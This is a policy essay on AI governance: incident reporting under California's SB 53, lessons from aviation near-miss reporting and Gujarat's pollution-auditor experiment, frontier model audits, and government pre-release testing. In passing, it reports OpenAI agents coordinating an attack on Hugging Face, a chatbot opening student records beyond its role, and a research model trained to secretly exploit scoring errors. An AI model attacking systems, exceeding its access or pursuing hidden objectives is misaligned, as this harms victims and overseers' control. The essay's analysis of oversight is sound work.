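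Neither the visa applications nor the false tip appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government anyway, and said it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI also published far more about the July attack than any US law required. Both examples count in favour of voluntary disclosure. But Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and OpenAI's link to the hijacking of a German website in May emerged only through a Reuters investigation.

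Within days, the White House's new AI task force responded by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and so compromises the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. What OpenAI's team saw in May would probably have met this definition. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but didn't become one.

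### August's proposals

Anna August, an auditor of AI systems, saw a much smaller near miss at a university that had hired her to check a chatbot. The chatbot answered questions about the academic calendar and similar matters, but she found that it had begun opening students' personal records, which it did not need. It did nothing further with them. The university's engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of the incident, because no rule required one and nobody was responsible for tracking such events.

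August (2026) points out in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that EU law would not have required a report either. The chatbot was not a high-risk system, the reporting duties for those systems do not start until December 2027, and an event that harms nobody does not count as a serious incident. Yet the same fault could do damage next time. August asks for records of systems acting outside their role at the start of every audit, and most organisations have none.

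August proposes that developers register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline. She also wants independent audits to cover the environments where companies test models, because the trouble at OpenAI began there. These measures would not require anyone to slow down. August thinks a pause is unlikely because no company or country can risk stopping first, so she would rather have independent observers monitor the race.

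The records are probably the most valuable part of this, because they cost little and an organisation that keeps them can notice when a small fault recurs. Registration before deployment would be less helpful in a case like OpenAI's, because the company had no plan to release the model that led the attack. A registry would have to include models from the start of training, or at least from their first extensive use inside the company. A developer might not yet know what the model can do, so it would need to update the entry after testing.

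### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

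Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and warn the people who can fix them. In return, the FAA generally will not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation that the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the reports, because airlines also got better aircraft, alarms that warn of high ground, and better training. Report counts don't measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to send a report. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides a more direct test by comparing US airlines' accidents and near misses from 1990 to 2007. Airlines had fewer accidents after near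 misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

That finding closely fits OpenAI's experience. An agent leaving a note for another agent in a software store does not look like the start of a break-in at another company. Requiring companies to record near misses may achieve little unless someone with enough expertise works out which ones matter.

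Confidentiality is also harder in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, so engineers at a rival could often guess which one had written a report. The reports also come from the company itself, which may face lawsuits. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and who knew about it would help a plaintiff as much as an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* therefore recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. If that protection covered the harm itself, a careless company could escape liability by filing a report. Aviation's exclusion of accidents is a good model for avoiding this.

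### Developers outside the rules

SB 53 targets frontier models, but its opening section acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that Anthropic compared with Mythos Preview, is already a good example. By the same rule of thumb used for the EU threshold, a model with 40 billion active parameters would need about 417 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly 28 times what DeepSeek used for V3. So Z.AI almost certainly had no duty under SB 53 to publish anything about GLM-5.3. The EU's lower threshold might cover such a model if its developer offers it in Europe, but enforcing the rule against a company in Beijing would be difficult.

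The laws can still provide early warning despite this gap, because they cover the largest American developers, whose closed models usually reach new capabilities first. OpenAI warned in its account of the July attack that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. If AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag holds, the first of these models could arrive between November 2026 and February 2027. They may take longer, because AISI measures the lag from a closed model's release and OpenAI's model was never on sale.

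After a capability has spread, though, developers' reports reveal very little about who is using it. New York's law lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when somebody else has modified its model, which is sensible but gives the authorities no more information. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find an experiment from June even more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer could report such a worm, so Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting. Victims, security firms and the companies that rent out computers could all contribute.

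### What companies leave out

Companies covered by SB 53 still have a lot of control over what outsiders learn. They can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, though they must describe what they removed and why. Their summaries of internal risks cover only the assessments they chose to carry out, so a company can report less to the state by doing fewer assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, the chair of the responsible California Assembly committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

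OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July attack. But Mission Local reports that they could look only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled its own investigation. Outsiders learned a lot from their report about the models, but much less about the people in charge of them. An audit that the company could not limit in this way would be a better check.

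Employees might fill some of these gaps. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee who made the report every month. However, these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to notice strange messages in a software store might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

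Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to learn about. They can be the most capable models, and their developers often test them with weaker safeguards than customers get. Developers send California regular summaries about them in confidence, and LawAI notes that the law does not authorise the state to share these. A software maker might therefore learn about a new hacking ability months after the developer and the state did, which would use up part of the adaptation buffer.

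### Making use of the reports

An incident report helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. Under California's SB 53, a report includes the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. These details would not be enough to explain how hundreds of agents came to cooperate. The Office of Emergency Services cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. It may share what it learns with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not with another developer whose systems have the same weakness. The public will get a yearly summary without company names, starting in January 2027.

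More reporting would also give agencies more to read. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. NASA's system handles about 100,000 aviation reports a year, so the volume alone may be manageable. But NASA employs experienced pilots and controllers to read its reports, and a state emergency office would have to compete with AI companies for people qualified to review AI incidents.

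Detailed reports could help attackers as well. The agents at OpenAI exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program that many companies use to store software. Publishing the method before the maker fixed the flaws would have shown criminals how to exploit them. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that even a published fix can reveal enough for an attack. SB 53 addresses this risk by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, but this also keeps the details from defenders who need them.

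LawAI proposes a better arrangement, in which the state would send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publish anonymised findings more often than once a year. Companies would also have to report any autonomous cyberattack or escape by a model from its controls, even if no one is harmed. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the definition of a critical safety incident, and OpenAI, which opposed an earlier, stricter bill, now says SB 53 should be stronger.

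## Independent audits

Developers write their own incident reports and safety summaries. An independent audit lets an outsider check these documents, provided the auditor has enough access and can report bad news without repercussions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against the law, its own policies and industry best practice. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing.

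### What an auditor can examine

| What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | The model with and without safeguards, and ideally its weights and training data |
| Safeguards | Permission to attack them, and records of flagged and banned accounts |
| Security against theft | Permission to attempt a break-in, and a list of who can copy the weights |
| Internal use | A list of unreleased models, logs of what they did, and entry to the test environments |
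| Whether the company follows its policies | Records of release decisions, and private interviews with staff |

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model requests and read its answers, as a customer does. Such testing can show that a model is able to write a working attack, but not that it is unable to, because safeguards may be blocking the answer or the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask.

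Auditors with deeper access to a model can find problems that others miss. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. Four teams are too few to settle the matter, but the result is what one would expect.

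Customers see almost nothing of the other items in the table. No test of OpenAI's products would have predicted the July attack on Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the attack. An auditor would be more likely to learn of this from a private interview than from a test result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, not just single models.

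Companies have good reason to worry about letting outsiders see so much, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or details of a weakness. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse documents that the auditor isn't allowed to see and pass on only its conclusions, but the auditor would have to trust that system.

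### How much an audit leaves on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about one system. AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by the end of 2025. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risks across the whole organisation.

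Auditors cannot yet work at AAL-3 or AAL-4, because the necessary methods don't exist. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-2 audit in the same month if the AAL-1 auditor accepted a false statement that the AAL-2 auditor checked.

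Audits also go out of date. A yearly audit could easily have missed the jump in hacking skills from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A new model or a serious incident would prompt another review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day.

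### The Gujarat experiment

Good access achieves little if the auditor has a reason to ignore problems. The strongest evidence on this comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a different way of hiring and paying factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, a court order had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed a licence, which they had to renew with the board every two years and could lose for a false report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

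But the plants chose the auditors and paid them. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. Plants paid about $480 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

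The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers chose at random. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, which was enough to cover honest work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

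Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges re-check plants in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. For particulate matter, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did, according to Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because auditors thought very low readings would look suspicious.

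Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest firms.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the new system also lowered average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the board kept its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. They think these plants had more reason to cut pollution once the board could believe the audits.

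The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks of the readings, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks. Comparisons outside the randomised design suggest that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

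Credit ratings offer a similar warning, though the evidence is weaker. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and a bond's issuer usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. But nobody assigned clients at random, and large clients may differ from small ones in other ways. Some of the bad mortgage ratings were honest mistakes about how many borrowers could default at once.

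### Which parts would work for AI companies

Central payment is the easiest part to copy. A government could charge each large developer a fee and let an independent body pay the auditors, so that no company could reward an auditor for a favorable report. Setting the fee would be difficult, because there have been too few thorough audits to know what one costs. If the fee is too low, auditors will skip work, as they did in Gujarat.

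An independent body could also assign the auditors, but choosing them at random requires several qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can properly test a frontier model, and fewer still can also inspect a company's security and interview its managers. Some of them depend on the developers for access or money. Once the body had excluded everyone with a conflict of interest, only one candidate might remain. Even then, the company would have lost its main leverage over the auditor, the power to choose a different one.

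A second team can check an auditor's measurements by repeating them. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, and both teams would need many runs, because a model's results vary. Interviews are harder to repeat, since the staff will already know the questions.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part, because it requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. In Gujarat, the re-checked reading served this purpose, but nobody can work out afterwards what the true risk of a catastrophe was in a year when none happened. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that avoids this problem, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An independent body could give auditors a model with a planted fault, as Marks and colleagues did, and pay more to those who find it. But this would reward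 auditors only for finding the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant.

Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator with strong powers to punish, including by cutting off a plant's electricity. Without these, more truthful audits might not have reduced pollution at all. Most risks from AI have no comparable limits. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will put pressure on companies that do badly. That could help, but it is a less certain penalty than losing electricity.

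Researchers also couldn't usefully repeat the experiment on AI companies. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose three for a new system. If the system had no effect, the chosen three would still have a 1-in-20 chance of outperforming all the others. Policymakers will have to rely largely on evidence from other industries.

### Who chooses the auditor

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report all findings to an independent board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

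Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an outside auditor by the 31st, but set no date for the auditors to finish. They also agreed to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. These standards apply to the companies rather than the auditors. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". An auditor could therefore judge a company against rules that the company finished writing a month after hiring the auditor.

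Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could audit controls it helped design, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its audit. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair. A similar gap appeared in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary safety pledges to the Biden administration. Some of the pledges called for outside oversight but, as O'Brien and Miller noted, did not specify who would do the auditing.

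| | Who chooses | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board | The plant, by hiring another; the board, by withdrawing the licence |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The pollution board | The board, but not the plant |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, under standard terms that prevent it from shopping for a lenient auditor | Unsettled; they want alternatives to payment by the company | A new accreditation programme | A supervisory body, by revoking accreditation |
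| White House accord | The company | The company | Nobody | Presumably the company |

In these respects, the accord gives auditors less independence than Gujarat's old system, which at least licensed them. The plan by Brundage and colleagues is much stronger. It would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. An "auditor of auditors", whose standards the government would approve, would supervise the profession.

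Their model for this supervisor is the body Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to oversee the auditors of US public companies. But those companies still pay their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives. Gujarat's old system also had licences, a limit on how long an auditor could work for the same client and a severe penalty for cheating, but its auditors still produced false reports on a large scale. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and the Gujarat results suggest that this work should be central to the plan.

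August is more concerned with auditors' access, and wants the law to require audits that include test environments. Such a law could stop a company from restricting its auditors as OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research. But a company that could choose its own auditor might still choose one who would not examine the test environment closely, so the law would also have to cover how auditors are appointed.

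### Models that nobody has to submit for audit

The main objection to audits as a response to diffusion is that they reach only companies that cooperate. Somebody who downloads GLM-5.3 and retrains it on a private machine will not submit to an audit. None of the accord's six signatories is Chinese, although Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, which would include GLM-5.3. However, they focus on closed models and say only part of their plan applies to open-weight ones. They also acknowledge that audits cost money, which could put careful companies at a disadvantage if careless ones avoid them.

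Audits can help prevent a capability from spreading through the theft of model weights, but they can't stop it from spreading once somebody has published the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for nonproliferation depends on companies protecting their weights, and a company may overestimate its own security. Auditors who try to break in provide more direct evidence than a written policy. But if they fail, this shows only that the company can resist attackers about as skilled as the auditors, who may be far less skilled than a state's best hackers.

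Audits can also make a developer's test results more believable. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told software makers to hurry, but a sceptic could have dismissed the announcement as advertising. Other companies may have reason to understate a dangerous capability, for example to avoid delaying a model's sale. An auditor who had repeated the main tests could tell a hospital or a software maker whether to take the announcement seriously. That advice matters even though the auditor has no contact with the eventual attackers, because open-weight models are likely to reach the same abilities later.

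With access to internal test records, an auditor could also establish how much warning defenders have. Published estimates of the lag leave out the time before a closed model's announcement. Suppose a company finds, three months before announcing a model, that the model can build working attacks. If an open-weight model follows four to seven months after the announcement, as AISI's estimate for cyber skills suggests, the capability spreads seven to ten months after the company discovers it. Defenders who hear nothing until the announcement lose three months of that time to prepare.

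Defenders can gain those months only if the auditor is allowed to tell someone outside the company. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing summaries and, in some cases, giving regulators the full report. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, wants independent assessment to work alongside compulsory government testing. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also urges governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. Requiring auditors to warn the government promptly of a dangerous new capability would give them more of that time.

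Audits of open-weight models are most useful just before release, while the developer can still decide against it. After release, anyone can test the weights without the developer's permission, but the training data usually remains private. Only someone with access to that data could confirm, for instance, that the developer had filtered out documents about dangerous pathogens. Some developers accept outside scrutiny before release. For example, OpenAI had third parties review its safety work for gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights.

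During Z.AI's two-week delay, an auditor using the simple methods that Fasano and colleagues later tried would probably have found that GLM-5.3's protections were still weak. Z.AI could have ignored the warning, since neither an auditor nor any agency outside China had the power to stop the release. But software makers would have known before 28 August that they could not rely on the model's refusals.

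## Government access to models and developers

A private auditor who finds a dangerous ability in a model can warn people but must rely on others to act. A government can test the model against classified knowledge of weapons, order its own agencies to prepare and, where the law allows, stop the release. How much of this a government can do depends on how much access developers give it.

### How far the access can go

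Under voluntary testing, a developer gives government testers access to a model before release. Even this limited arrangement can provide earlier warning. Suppose the testers get access 30 days before release, take 10 days to find that the model can build working attacks, and tell power companies immediately. The companies then have 20 extra days to prepare, in addition to the four to seven months that AISI estimates an open-weight model needs to catch up. But the developer can provide the model late or not at all.

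Compulsory testing removes that choice, which matters most when a company wants to hide something or release before a competitor. A test just before release still misses models that a company uses only internally, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators working inside the company could notice a new ability during training or early internal use, months before any release.

The power to delay or block a release is another way to gain time. While a model stays off the market, customers can't misuse it and competitors can't distil it. But other developers continue their own research, so holding back one model for six months gains little if a company abroad releases an equally good one after two months. Blocking has the most lasting effect on open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. However, a government can block only the developers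 within its reach.

The state can also use an unreleased model itself. Before criminals have a comparable model, government security teams could search the software of hospitals and water companies for flaws and send people to help fix them. But intelligence agencies could use the same access to find flaws to exploit, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether an agency was helping to fix flaws or exploiting them.

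### What governments could do in late 2026

AISI is part of Britain's science and technology ministry and has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release. It tests closed models by agreement with their developers. Since 2024, its policy has been to publish only some results, leaving out trade secrets and details that could harm national security.

Voluntary access had a slow start. Several companies agreed to testing before release at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, but a few months later Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that it was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would give the companies' voluntary agreements legal force and make AISI more independent of ministers. In 2025 the government delayed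 the bill until at least 2026. A law of the kind Kyle described would let AISI insist on testing a model but would not by itself let it block the model's release.

CAISI is part of a standards agency in the US Department of Commerce that does not regulate AI. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test major new models before and after release. CAISI can start testing an open-weight model as soon as the weights are public. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release and published the results nine days later. It measured the model's abilities and also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. A month is quick for a public agency, but anyone could have downloaded the model in that time.

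The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model for testing and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

The United States has tried to combine voluntary review with occasional bans. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that a 2 June order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet less than two weeks later the administration imposed its worldwide ban on Mythos and, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount, barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model. Officials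 lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

The White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain because AISI can give little early warning about American models it can't see before release.

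The framework covers certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The government therefore does not review open-weight models before release, even though a company cannot withdraw them afterward as it could a closed model. Extending the review to open-weight models would be difficult. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a strict reviewer might never clear a capable one, since its safeguards can be removed. They want CAISI to develop tests that assume the safeguards will fail, so that officials have an option other than banning a worrying release.

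The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally delays their release. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins think CAISI has the government's deepest expertise in AI. CAISI may well know more about AI but have too few people to do the testing. If Congress wants a civilian agency to test these models, it will have to fund a larger one.

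### Three proposals for a law

Developers have proposed giving governments more power over them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development but wants a law to slow it down. Microsoft's December paper calls for compulsory government testing. Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The three proposals differ most over who could stop a model and how.

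| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's plan, November | Microsoft's paper, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government agencies or third parties they license, plus evaluators inside companies | The government, for the most advanced models, alongside companies and independent assessors |
| Who decides | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The government | The government |
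| What standard | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | An "unacceptable risk to the public" | Safety standards that governments would set |
| What appeal | The developer can defend itself in court before any block | A "well-defined administrative process" | Legislation would have to provide one |

The draft bill sets the highest bar. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the expected harm would have to pass the damage and casualty thresholds in California's SB 53 and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who saw an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, and only Commerce could suspend a model.

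Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves and that the court would not have to defer to them or to Commerce. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model on sale. Commerce could not write stricter standards later, and states could not write them instead. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July that would set standards for evaluators, though he thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape.

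The word "imminent" could be the biggest obstacle. A model that helps novices make pathogens might be dangerous for years before anyone could point to a particular attack. Hong and colleagues' careful laboratory trial could neither show nor rule out a modest benefit to novices, and a judge would rarely have better evidence before a model's release.

Amodei's plan, published about six weeks after the leak, addresses several of these complaints. Governments would license the testers, and they could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank supervisors, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’,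 a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

The plan also includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If so, a single wait could use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. Amodei hopes to protect the lead with export controls, limits on renting chips and action against distillation, so the plan depends on controls that have so far proved leaky.

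Microsoft proposes a law that would authorise a series of steps in advance, rather than leaving the government to choose between approving and banning a model. The steps would start with more information, testing and monitoring. If those were not enough, the government could restrict a developer's access to computing power or take stronger control itself. Providers would also have to check who was buying large amounts of computing power or access to high-risk capabilities. For a capability that will spread anyway, the early steps are probably the most useful, because they produce warnings without requiring the government to prove a catastrophe first.

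### Capture and arbitrary power

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which is when an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Karpf (2026) had already observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

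Testing rules can favour large firms because compliance often costs every firm about the same. If a compulsory test cost $5 million, it would add 5% to a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to a $1 billion one. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small firms. But a developer of open-weight models a few months behind the frontier might count as "near", and its models might fail any test run on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards.

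Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the draft bill shows a company more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can welcome rules that burden its rivals while resisting those that burden itself. But the bill's text matters more than Anthropic's motives, because evaluators who certify themselves and are paid by the developer would face much the same temptations as Gujarat's auditors, whoever proposed the arrangement.

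After the June ban, Anthropic had reason to fear that the government would use its power arbitrarily. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority, in which good relations with the White House might matter as much as safety. Anthropic said the vulnerability behind the ban was common in openly available models and, if so, the ban punished one company without removing the danger.

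Arbitrary decisions can also discourage developers from warning the government early. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who discover a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to report it if they expect a sudden ban. A government could ease that concern by publishing its standards and explaining its decisions to the developer. It could also make an emergency block expire after, say, 30 days unless a court extended it. The technical evidence could stay secret, as it does in other national security cases.

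### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The argument over secrecy became much more urgent when AI systems began finding weaknesses in encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

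Cryptographers gain confidence in a method when many people try to break it and fail. They are also replacing today's most common methods with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), therefore thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. If a proposed method like HAWK has a flaw, engineers would much rather learn of it before they install the method everywhere.

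By December the companies had become much more guarded. On 2 December, the NSA urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum methods, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, it joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

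The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei's account also includes Google, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption in general use, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

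In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on 5 December, the two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but announced no pause. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

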